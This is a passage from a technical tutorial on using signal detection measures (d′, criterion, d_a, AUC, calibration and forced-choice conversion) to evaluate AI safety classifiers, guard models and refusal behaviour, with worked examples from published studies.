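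R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained to reason before it answers. Its d′ is 1.79, compared with 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B, and its c is close to zero. The extra training, together with the reasoning, seems to have increased sensitivity and reduced bias.

However, the low d′ of Llama-3.1-8B may be due in large part to the prompt. On the WildGuard items, its d′ was about 0.3 with the original letters and 1.5 with the letters swapped. On the XSTest items, it rose from 0.8 to 2.2 when Hu reworded the instructions. If a preference for the letter A had only moved the threshold, d′ would have stayed the same, so the prompt must also have affected the model in some other way. The 0.40 figure describes Llama-3.1-8B with one particular prompt and shouldn't be treated as a measure of what the model can recognise.

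Averaging the rates over seven benchmarks also distorts d′, for the same reason that averaging over the two letterings does. OLMo-2-7B has a d′ of about −0.1 on BeaverTails, where it missed 94% of the harmful items, and about 2.3 on XSTest. Calculating d′ separately for each benchmark, with the log-linear correction, and then averaging gives about 1.4 for OLMo-2-7B instead of 1.19. The same method gives 2.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the order of the three doesn't change. Hu's paper doesn't break down the results for gpt-4.1-mini by benchmark, so the close match between that model and Qwen2.5-32B is based only on the averaged rates.

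Hu also tested four guard models on the six benchmarks other than Ethics. Qwen2.5-32B's rates, averaged over the same six, are included for comparison.

| Classifier | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.891 | 0.131 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.913 | 0.202 | 2.2 | −0.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.655 | 0.048 | 2.1 | +0.6 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.833 | 0.187 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.498 | 0.038 | 1.8 | +0.9 |

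Hu found that the guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models do on average. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma do so largely because they seldom flag anything, and neither is more sensitive than Qwen2.5-32B. WildGuard does slightly better, but its training data overlaps with the benchmark of the same name, as does Aegis's.

### System prompts

The same calculation can show how a change of instructions affects a model. Gupta and Tanwisuth used it this way in their November 2026 study, counting refusals as flags.

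They wrote 72 prompts in eight families, each telling the model to prioritize one thing: answering, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, distrusting outside text, offering safe help, or processing harmful text without following it. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones stated when it applied, and those at the third level added a fallback for uncertain cases.

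Ten open-weight models received 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every prompt. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings, applied the log-linear correction and obtained 312 values each of d′ and c (13 models × 8 families × 3 levels of clarity).

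They then estimated how much each factor mattered using partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Partial eta squared for d′ | Partial eta squared for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The choice of model mattered most for both measures. Average d′ ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Prompt families differed much less, with d′ averaging 2.46 for prompts that stressed answering and 2.25 for those that stressed evidence. Most comparisons between prompt families showed no significant difference in d′, and the direction of the difference varied by model.

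The effect on c was more consistent. Average c fell from 0.55 with answering prompts to 0.30 with refusing ones. For a model with a typical d′ of 2.37, that shift would raise the share of unsafe requests refused from about 74% to 81%, and the share of safe requests refused from about 4% to 7%.

Clearer prompts also made models refuse more readily. The average criterion c fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit ones and 0.363 with a fallback. Average d′ did not differ significantly across the three prompt types (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, respectively).

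However, the models may have refused more because more of the prompts told them to, rather than because of clarity. The vague prompts in the answering family don't mention refusing, whereas all but one of the families have fallback prompts that tell the model to refuse something, usually a clearly harmful request.

### How far the system-prompt results reach

The figures for the three proprietary models are the weakest part of the study. The 28 requests shared by all 13 models include only eight unsafe ones. Each model's average d′ pools nine prompts per family, but repeating the same eight requests under different prompts reveals little about how a model treats other unsafe requests. Gemini's 4.08 is therefore a rough figure. Gupta and Tanwisuth also excluded empty responses that a provider had blocked. Blocking an unsafe request works much like refusing it, so excluding these responses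 could make a model look less protected than it is in use.

The main result, that prompts shift c more than d′, doesn't depend on those three models. With only the ten open-weight models, partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.360 for c and 0.063 for d′. With all 13 models and only the 28 shared requests, the values were 0.215 and 0.060, respectively. The absolute values of d′ changed with the set of requests, which is a reason not to compare them across studies.

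The labels are another source of error. Llama-3.1-8B, also one of the 13 models tested, sorted every response into one of six types, such as refusal, compliance or safe help, without seeing the request. It judged each response three times, with different instructions each time, and gave the same label all three times for 75% of responses. A panel of other models judged most of the rest. One human rater then labelled 105 responses from the proprietary models and agreed with the final labels on 72.

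Much of the disagreement was over safe help, meaning a response that declines the harmful part of a request and offers something else. The human rater put 27 responses in this category, and the automated labels matched on only five. Of the others, 15 were labeled compliance and six refusal. But d′ and c depend only on whether a response is labeled a refusal, and agreement was better on that distinction. The automated labels matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the human rater called refusals.

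A more basic problem is that a model can recognise a request as harmful without refusing it. If it responds with a clarifying question or a safe alternative, the analysis counts a miss. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses in the study. Prompts that stressed clarification raised that share from 32% to 47%, and their average d′ was fairly low, at 2.28. The models may have recognised harm just as well under those prompts but expressed it differently. Gupta and Tanwisuth acknowledge this limit, and that their formulas assume the two curves have equal spread.

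Other context may have effects similar to those of system prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies d′ and c to language models that accept or reject other systems' recommendations. Its hypothesis is that a longer record of the work behind a recommendation makes these models more inclined to reject it, which raises false alarms on correct work without necessarily lowering d′.

### Models that predict their own refusals

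In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested four models and found that a high d′ doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request, then made the same request in a fresh conversation. The test used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. A hit was a refusal that the model had predicted, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal that didn't happen.

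Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 versus 2.40), but its predictions were correct less often (80.0% versus 88.9%). Its lower accuracy was due to its criterion, which was −0.86, compared with +0.18 for GPT-5.2. Llama predicted far too many refusals, so its predictions were 98.9% correct for requests that it consistently refused but only 68.7% correct for those that it consistently answered.

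These values of d′ measure how well a model predicts its own behaviour, and a model could predict its refusals perfectly while refusing the wrong requests. The values also depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil's main analysis included partial refusals, in which a model declines part of a request and helps with the rest. Counting only full refusals cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8% but left Llama's almost unchanged at 79.7%, which moved Llama ahead of GPT-5.2.

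## Using graded scores when the two distributions differ in spread

The values of d′ so far assume that harmful and harmless scores are equally spread. A tester can't check this assumption from yes/no labels, which give only two numbers, H and F. The equal-spread model has two unknowns, the distance between the averages and the position of the threshold, so it fits any pair of rates exactly. If the spreads can differ, there are three unknowns, and many combinations of distance, spread and threshold fit the same pair. Graded scores solve this problem because each threshold the tester tries adds another pair of rates.

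### One classifier, several values of d′

Suppose classifier A's scores for harmless items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while its scores for harmful items have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The scores for harmful items might vary more because some of these items are blatant and others are disguised.

A threshold of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the harmless average, so z(F) = −0.5. It is 1.5 points below the harmful average, or 0.75 of the harmful scores' standard deviation, so z(H) = 0.75 and d′ = 1.25. Raising the threshold to 2 gives z(F) = −2, z(H) = 0 and d′ = 2.0. The classifier hasn't changed, but a tester who looked only at d′ would conclude that its sensitivity had risen by 60%.

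| Threshold | F | H | z(F) | z(H) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.841 | 0.933 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.773 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.500 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.309 | −3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.26 |

The criterion c also changes meaning slightly. A c of 0 still marks the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate, but that threshold is no longer midway between the two averages. For classifier A, the threshold is 0.67 and the midpoint is 1.

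### Tracing the curve and reading its slope

To draw an ROC curve from graded scores:

1. Count only the items with the highest score as flagged, and calculate H and F.
2. Lower the threshold by one value and calculate H and F again. Continue until only the items with the lowest score count as passed. A six-point scale gives five pairs of rates.
3. Plot H against F for the ROC curve.
4. Convert the rates to z(H) and z(F) and plot those against each other. This is the z-ROC.
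5. Fit a straight line to the z-ROC and read its slope, s.

If both sets of scores are bell-shaped, the z-ROC is a straight line, and its slope is the harmless standard deviation divided by the harmful one. For classifier A, lowering the threshold from 2 to 0.5 raises z(F) by 1.5 and z(H) by 0.75, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the spreads are equal, and a slope above 1 means the harmless scores vary more. If the z-ROC is clearly curved, at least one set of scores isn't bell-shaped.

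With a slope of 1, every threshold gives the same d′, so comparing d′ across thresholds is a quick check for equal spread. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills*, a study of musical listening, applied this check to each listener's confidence ratings. The equal-spread assumption held for some listeners and clearly failed for others.

Slopes vary too much for a tester to borrow one from another study. In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) report an average slope of about 0.8 in tests of human memory, but individuals range from 0.5 to above 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 in language models.

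### Computing d_a

The measure d_a takes the slope into account:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

The expression in the second bracket is the height of the z-ROC line where z(F) = 0, so it is the same for every point on the line. For classifier A it is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0 + 1 = 1 at a threshold of 2. The square root is √(2/1.25), or 1.26, so d_a is 1.26 at both thresholds. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d′.

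If the scores are bell-shaped, the AUC follows from d_a. In Excel the formula is NORMSDIST(d_a/SQRT(2)), which gives 0.81 for classifier A.

The slope s must multiply z(F). The formula in Cacioli's paper multiplies z(H) by s instead, which would give classifier A values of 1.11 and 2.53 at the two thresholds.

Levi and colleagues tested d_a by simulating 10,000 memory experiments for each of 1,962 settings. Each experiment compared two conditions with the same sensitivity but different thresholds, and they counted how often a statistical test at the 5% level wrongly found a difference in sensitivity. When the slope was 0.8 and each of 100 participants completed 256 trials per condition, the test on d′ found a false difference every time. More data made false differences more common with d′, because unequal spread distorts d′ by a fixed amount, which a larger study detects more reliably.

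With bell-shaped scores, the error rate for d_a usually stayed close to 5%. It rose to about 10% with 100 participants and only 64 trials per condition, too few trials to estimate each slope well. The d_a measure also failed when the simulated scores had a rectangular distribution. Levi and colleagues recommend estimating the slope from at least three pairs of rates.

Cacioli's results show that d_a can mislead on real scores. Cacioli measured how well a model's word probabilities separated its correct answers to factual questions from its wrong ones. In one comparison, Mistral-7B had a d_a of 1.97 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 1.39, and Cacioli concluded that Mistral discriminated better. But Mistral's AUC was lower, at 0.71 against 0.77. Bell-shaped scores with a d_a of 1.97 would have an AUC of about 0.92, so the bell-shaped assumption behind d_a fitted Mistral's scores badly. Mistral's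 d_a also fell by about 0.45 on average when Cacioli grouped the scores into bins with equal numbers of scores instead of bins of equal width, while the AUC barely changed. This problem is easy to catch by comparing the measured AUC with the one that d_a implies.

### Reading results that come without scores

Many published tests report only H and F. When the slope is below 1, a higher threshold gives a higher d′, as it does for classifier A. Levi and colleagues therefore suggest checking which classifier had the higher threshold. If the classifier with the lower threshold has the higher d′, its advantage is probably real. If the one with the higher threshold has the higher d′, unequal spread could explain the entire difference.

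The near-tie in d′ between gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B in Hu's test depends on the assumption of equal spread, because gpt-4.1-mini flags less readily than Qwen2.5-32B. If both models had a slope of 0.8, d_a would be 2.1 for gpt-4.1-mini and 2.3 for Qwen2.5-32B. With a slope of 0.5, the values would be 1.9 and 2.3. Qwen2.5-32B would be more sensitive in both cases, but slopes above 1 would reverse the order. The word probabilities that Hu recorded could show which model is more sensitive.

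Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts is less vulnerable to this problem. With a slope of 0.5, the 0.25 difference in average c between answering and refusing prompts would by itself change d′ by about 0.17, which is about the same size as the differences in d′ between prompt families. Some of those small differences may therefore come from shifts in the threshold, which would strengthen the study's conclusion that prompts mainly change bias.

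### AUC and partial AUC

The AUC doesn't require bell-shaped scores. It is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and most of that range is irrelevant for a filter that must produce few false alarms. If two classifiers' ROC curves cross, which is likely when the spreads are unequal, the one with the higher AUC can have the lower hit rate in the range that matters.

Suppose that classifier B has equally spread scores and a d′ of 1.5. Its curve crosses classifier A's at a false-alarm rate of 16%:

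| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Hit rate at 31% false alarms | 77% | 84% |
| Hit rate at 2.3% false alarms | 50% | 31% |
| Average hit rate from 0 to 5% false alarms | 49% | 30% |

B has the higher AUC, but A is much better for a filter that must rarely raise a false alarm.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in a Llama model they had trained to classify unsafe text. Letting the model reason before its verdict raised its accuracy but cut its hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning pushed the model's probabilities towards 0 and 1, so many of its false alarms had nearly as much confidence as its hits.

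The partial AUC is the area under one part of the curve, usually from a false-alarm rate of 0 up to the highest acceptable rate. For a limit of 5%, the largest possible area is 0.05, so the raw number is hard to interpret. *pROC*, a package for the statistics program R, can rescale the area using McClish's method so that 0.5 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. On that scale, with a limit of 5%, classifier A scores 0.74 and classifier B scores 0.64.

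The partial AUC result depends on the false-alarm limit. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts McClish's comparison of CT scan readings made with and without the patient's clinical history. The two curves differed significantly at a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. A tester should therefore choose the limit before seeing the results. Partial AUC also needs plenty of harmless items. With 100 of them, only the five highest-scoring ones determine the curve below a 5% false-alarm rate.

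| Measure | What it needs | What it assumes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | One pair of rates | Bell-shaped scores with equal spread | The spreads differ and the thresholds being compared also differ |
| d_a | At least three pairs of rates | Bell-shaped scores | The scores have another shape, or there are too few to estimate the slope |
| AUC | Graded scores | No particular shape | The ROC curves cross, or the scores take only a few values |
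| Partial AUC | Graded scores and a limit on false alarms | That the limit suits the intended use | There are few harmless items, or the tester chooses the limit afterwards |

### Scores that pile up on a few values

A prompted model that writes a suspicion score may use only a small part of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini rated answers to mathematics, science, coding and general requests. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score 78.9% of the time. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 58.5% of the time, apparently because it favours round numbers. Models differ in how much of the scale they use. When models in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, the GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while Qwen3-235B gave scores close to 10. These models were rating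 quality, but monitors that write suspicion scores probably behave similarly.

When many items get the same score, the tester has few usable thresholds. If a monitor gives its top score to 3% of harmless items, no threshold has a false-alarm rate between 0 and 3%. A tester who allows a false-alarm rate of at most 1% has to set the threshold above the top score, where the monitor flags nothing and its hit rate is zero.

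Chegini and colleagues observed this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. They compared its stated confidence, from 0 to 100, with the probabilities of its verdict words. With its reasoning switched off, the stated scores gave a hit rate of zero at 1% false alarms on five of nine safety test sets, including XSTest, where the word probabilities caught 94.9% of the harmful items at the same false-alarm rate. Yet the two kinds of score ranked items similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8, so the low hit rates came largely from the coarseness of the stated scores.

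Coarse scores also distort the AUC. The usual method joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines, which cut off some of the area under the true curve. If classifier A reported only three values, with divisions at 0.5 and 2, its measured AUC would be 0.80, close to the true 0.81. With divisions at 2 and 3, it would be 0.74. Levi and colleagues found in simulations that the AUC from a six-point scale often showed false differences in sensitivity when the thresholds differed. Calculating the AUC from finely graded scores avoids this distortion.

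The best remedy is to use word probabilities where they are available. For numerical ratings, *TrustJudge* (2025) replaces the most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that 8 is the most likely score for two items, with a probability of 60%. If the remaining 40% is on 9 for one item and on 3 for the other, their averages are 8.4 and 6.0, so they are no longer tied. When the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a tester can average several ratings of each item. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one rating in five differed from the model's most common rating of the same reply, so repeated ratings carry extra information.

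A threshold chosen on one scale may also fail on another. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well (AUC 0.875). But when they replaced the 0-to-5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 and converted both to percentages, 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 percentage points.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the items it rates as 80% likely to be harmful are harmful. Calibration is separate from sensitivity. If 20% of items are harmful, a classifier that gives every item a probability of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish harmful items from harmless ones. One that gives every harmful item 0.4 and every harmless item 0.1 separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Calibration is also separate from the criterion, because moving the threshold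 changes which items are flagged but not the stated probabilities.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the calibration of nine guard models on public safety benchmarks. They used expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts by the guard's confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. The lowest average ECEs were 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge. The researchers describe an ECE above 10% as poor. Several guards gave most of their verdicts with 90 to 100% confidence.

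On prompts written to bypass safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at least 86% of its verdicts were correct, so overconfidence can explain at most 14 points of the ECE. WildGuard must also have been underconfident in many of its correct verdicts.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the log odds by a single number, T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.90 becomes 0.75, 0.60 becomes 0.55, and 0.50 stays the same. An item that scored higher than another still does, so the ROC curve, AUC and d_a don't change. With a threshold of 0.5, the hit rate, false-alarm rate and criterion don't change either. Any other threshold has to be rescaled to keep them the same, so 0.80 would become 0.67.

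Liu and colleagues chose each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to the other benchmarks, with modest gains. Llama Guard's average ECE on replies fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by the probability the guard gives that label for a blank input. This too preserves the ranking but moves the threshold. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt whose original probability of being unsafe is above 0.5%, rather than above 50%. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The improvement on HarmBench isn't evidence of better judgement, because a guard that flagged everything with 100% confidence would have an ECE of zero on a test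 made only of harmful requests.

Calibration also depends on the base rate, unlike d_a and the AUC. Suppose a guard is calibrated on a test set in which half the items are harmful. If only 1% of its real traffic is harmful, and the score distributions for harmful and harmless items stay the same, an item it scores at 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being harmful.

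## Running a forced-choice test and recovering d-prime

A forced-choice test produces one figure, the share of pairs in which the classifier picked the harmful item. Under certain conditions, a tester can convert this share into the d′ that the classifier would have on single items. The conversion takes one spreadsheet formula, but the conditions often don't hold, especially when the pairs are matched.

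### Building the pairs

*XSTest*, which Hu used for single-item scoring, also provides pairs. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then made small edits to produce 200 clearly unsafe prompts. For example, the safe prompts include a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person.

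The safe prompts come in ten types, with 25 prompts of each. In six types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and historical events, each safe prompt has its own unsafe counterpart, which gives 150 pairs. In the other four types, which concern discrimination and privacy, each unsafe prompt is the counterpart of two safe ones. A tester who wants every prompt to appear in only one pair can pick one of the two safe prompts at random, for a total of 200 pairs.

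Röttger and colleagues wrote the unsafe prompts mainly to catch models that comply with everything, and they warn that these prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety. A good result on the pairs shows that a classifier can handle short English questions with alarming words, but it may still miss long or disguised requests.

The instructions should state that exactly one of the two items is harmful. Düvel and Kopiez make the same point about human participants, who have to know that both kinds of item are always present. The test should also present each pair in both orders, because models often favour one position. With 100 pairs, this gives 200 trials, and 170 correct answers would be an accuracy of 85%.

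### From accuracy to d′

The conversion assumes that the classifier gives each item a score and picks the item with the higher one. It has five steps:

1. Set the scale so that harmless scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the spreads are equal, harmful scores have an average of d′ and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Subtract the harmless score from the harmful one in each pair. The classifier is right whenever the difference is above zero.
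3. The average difference is d′ − 0, or d′.
4. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. When two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
5. The differences also form a bell curve. Zero is d′/√2 standard deviations below its average, so the share of differences above zero is Φ(d′/√2).

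The function Φ is the reverse of z. It converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the area below that position. The formulas are therefore:

accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

An accuracy of 85% gives z = 1.04 and d′ = 1.47. In Excel the formula is SQRT(2)*NORMSINV(0.85). A tester can check a spreadsheet against the value in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, where a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct for an observer who favours neither position.

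The same d′ produces different percentages in different designs:

| d′ | One item at a time, c = 0 | Two items, one harmful | Four items, one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 96% |

A d′ of 2 predicts 84% correct on single items and 92% correct on pairs, so a classifier with those scores hasn't necessarily gained anything from seeing two items.

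### Why paired accuracy equals the AUC

If a harmless item has a score of t, the probability that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher is the hit rate at a threshold of t. Averaging this probability over all harmless items gives the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates, which is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This holds even if the scores aren't bell-shaped. *Task-Based Optimization of Computed Tomography Imaging Systems* (2015) uses this equality to compare people with a mathematical observer, taking people's share of correct choices between two images as an estimate of their AUC.

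If harmful and harmless scores differ in spread, the same formula gives d_a instead of d′. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) defines d_a as √2 times the z-score of the AUC. Classifier A from the previous section had averages 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The difference between a harmful and a harmless score therefore has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, and the accuracy is Φ(2/√5), or 81.4%. Converting this accuracy back gives a d_a of 1.26, the same value the graded scores gave.

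A forced-choice test therefore measures d_a without needing the slope of the z-ROC, but it can't measure the slope itself. An equal-spread classifier with a d′ of 1.26 would also get 81% of pairs right, but at a false-alarm rate of 2.3% it would catch only 23% of harmful items, while classifier A would catch 50%.

### The missing √2

Some researchers leave out the √2, so published values of d′ from forced-choice tests can be on different scales. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, people saw one human and one AI answer and had to say which came from the author they were told to look for. The analysis counted "first" as a hit when the target came first and as a false alarm when the target came second, then calculated d′ as z(H) − z(F), without dividing by √2.

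For someone who is right 80% of the time in both orders, H is 0.80 and F is 0.20, so this method gives a d′ of 1.68. The conversion for pairs gives 1.19, which is smaller by a factor of √2. The larger scale is fine for comparisons within one study, but a reader who compared 1.68 with a d′ from single items would wrongly conclude that seeing two items had improved discrimination. Omitting the √2 from the conversion for pairs and reporting z(accuracy) alone gives 0.84, which is too low.

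The correction applies only to tests that present two items. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* omits it for an experiment in which people chose between two colours for a single object, because that task has one item and two possible answers. A prompt that asks whether one text is "(A) unsafe or (B) safe" is also a one-item task, so the correction does not apply.

### More than two items

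A tester can also show one harmful item among several harmless ones. With m items in all, the accuracy is:

accuracy = ∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)^(m − 1) dx

Here x is the harmful item's score and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Each harmless item scores below x with probability Φ(x), so all m − 1 of them do with probability Φ(x)^(m − 1). The integral averages this probability over the harmful item's possible scores. With m = 2, the integral reduces to Φ(d′/√2).

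A spreadsheet can find d′ from the accuracy by trial and error, since no simple formula converts one to the other. The tester lists values of x from −5 to 8 in steps of 0.1, calculates the expression for each using a guessed d′, and multiplies the sum of the results by 0.1 to get the predicted accuracy. Excel's Goal Seek can then adjust d′ until the predicted accuracy matches the observed accuracy.

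The d′ recovered from a given accuracy depends heavily on the number of items. An accuracy of 80.4% corresponds to a d′ of 1.91 with four items but only 1.21 with two.

### When the conversion works

The result equals the single-item d′ (or d_a, if the spreads differ) only under six conditions:

- The classifier has the same evidence in both tasks. If seeing the two items together reveals something that neither reveals alone, the converted d′ will be too high.
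- The two scores in a pair are independent. Matched items tend to score high or low together, which also makes the converted d′ too high.
- The classifier compares scores. A language model might instead label each item "safe" or "unsafe" and guess when the labels agree. With a true d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold, it would get 84% of pairs right, which converts to 1.41. With a c of −1, it would label so many harmless items "unsafe" that its accuracy fell to 74%, which converts to 0.90.
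- The order of the items has no effect. A preference for one position usually lowers accuracy, and García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found such effects to be strong and common in human tests, as they reported in *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011).
- The classifier doesn't lapse. If it answers at random on 5% of pairs, perhaps because it misreads the instructions, a true d′ of 3 converts to 2.5, while a true d′ of 1 barely changes, to 0.94.
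- Accuracy is below the ceiling. A perfect score converts to infinity, and adding half a count to the right answers and half to the wrong ones gives 3.6 for 100 correct pairs out of 100. A single error lowers that to 3.1, whereas going from 80 correct to 79 changes d′ by only 0.05.

The third condition is easy to overlook because people often choose forced choice to remove response bias. If a model labels the items separately, the bias returns because its accuracy on pairs depends on its threshold.

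These failures push d′ in different directions and can partly cancel out, so a plausible value is no evidence that the conditions hold. The best check is to also score the same items one at a time, calculate √2 × z(AUC), and compare the result with the forced-choice d′.

### Correlated scores in matched pairs

Matched items share a topic and much of their wording, so anything that raises the score of one will often raise the score of the other. A classifier that reacts strongly to the word "kill" will give a high score both to the question about the Python process and to the one about a person. This correlation, r, reduces the variance of the difference from 2 to 2(1 − r), because whatever the two scores share disappears in the subtraction. The accuracy becomes:

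accuracy = Φ(d′/√(2(1 − r)))

The usual conversion then gives d′/√(1 − r) instead of d′. For a classifier with a true d′ of 1.5:

| Correlation within pairs | Accuracy on pairs | d′ from the usual conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.890 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.933 | 2.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.983 | 3.00 |

The classifier is equally good in every row, and only the matching changes. The earlier example with weapons, drugs and fraud was an extreme case, in which the scores within pairs were almost perfectly correlated.

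The larger number is still useful. In the simplest model, each score is the sum of a part shared by both items in the pair and a part specific to that item. With r = 0.5, half of the variance is shared, so the item-specific parts have a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.71. The averages are 1.5 apart, which gives a d′ of 1.5/0.71, or 2.12. The classifier would have this d′ on single items if they all had the same topic and style, so the figure overstates how well one threshold would work on mixed traffic.

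The tester can recover the ordinary d′ in two ways. If the classifier also provides single-item scores, the tester can calculate r from the matched pairs and use d′ = √(2(1 − r)) × z(accuracy). In the third row of the table, that gives 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Using those scores to compute the AUC over all pairs is simpler, though. If the classifier gives no scores, the tester can pair each harmful item with a randomly chosen harmless one and run the test again. Random pairing removes the correlation on average, and the change in accuracy shows how much the matching contributed.

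### What a side-by-side view adds

Matching can also break the first condition, that the classifier has the same evidence in both tasks. When two prompts differ by only a word or two, putting them side by side shows which words matter, and that information is missing when the classifier sees only one of the prompts.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 language models both ways on the same pairs. The models judged sentences that differed only in which word was emphasized. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer to "Who did Phil give a book to?", while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The study used 282 such pairs, each with the emphasis marked in eight ways, such as capitals or italics.

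In the forced-choice version, the models received both sentences, in both orders, and chose the better one. In the single-item version, they received one sentence and answered yes or no to whether it was acceptable. Pasternak counted a pair as correct if the model leaned further towards "yes" for the better sentence. Guessing gives 50% in both versions, and the two results should have been about equal if the models had used the same evidence in the same way.

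Forced choice generally did better, especially in larger models. The best result was 95.3%, from Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. When Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, single-item judgements fell to around chance, but the larger models still did well on forced choice. Pasternak suggests that seeing both sentences clarifies what the question is about, but adds that better instructions might have improved the single-item results.

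The study concerned grammar and meaning rather than safety, and the earlier study of replies to hate speech found no consistent advantage for either method, so a safety tester can't assume the advantage does or doesn't exist. A model that does well on pairs and poorly on single items may have a badly placed threshold, or it may have needed the second item to detect what was harmful about the first. Comparing paired accuracy with the AUC from single-item scores for the same matched pairs can separate these explanations. A misplaced threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so they would still rank the pairs correctly.

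Pasternak also ran a control with the context removed. Neither sentence in a pair was then better than the other, so accuracy should have been 50%. The larger models scored slightly above that, so the sentences themselves contained some clues to the intended answer. A safety tester could run a similar check by measuring how often a crude rule, such as choosing the longer prompt, picks the harmful prompt in a pair.

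### Tests of the conversion on people

Psychologists have checked the √2 rule by giving people both kinds of test. In *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, Jang, Wixted and Huber (2009) had 34 students study a list of 280 words. The students then saw 140 single words, half of them from the list, and 140 pairs that each included one word from the list. The two kinds of trial came in random order, and the students rated their confidence on a six-point scale in both.

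With one student excluded, the group results for single words and pairs agreed closely. The single-word ratings had a slope of 0.72 and gave a d_a of 0.89. For the pairs, Jang and colleagues report a d′ of 1.25 without dividing by √2, which corresponds to 0.88 on the single-item scale. The single-word results predict an accuracy of 74% on pairs, and the students averaged 73%.

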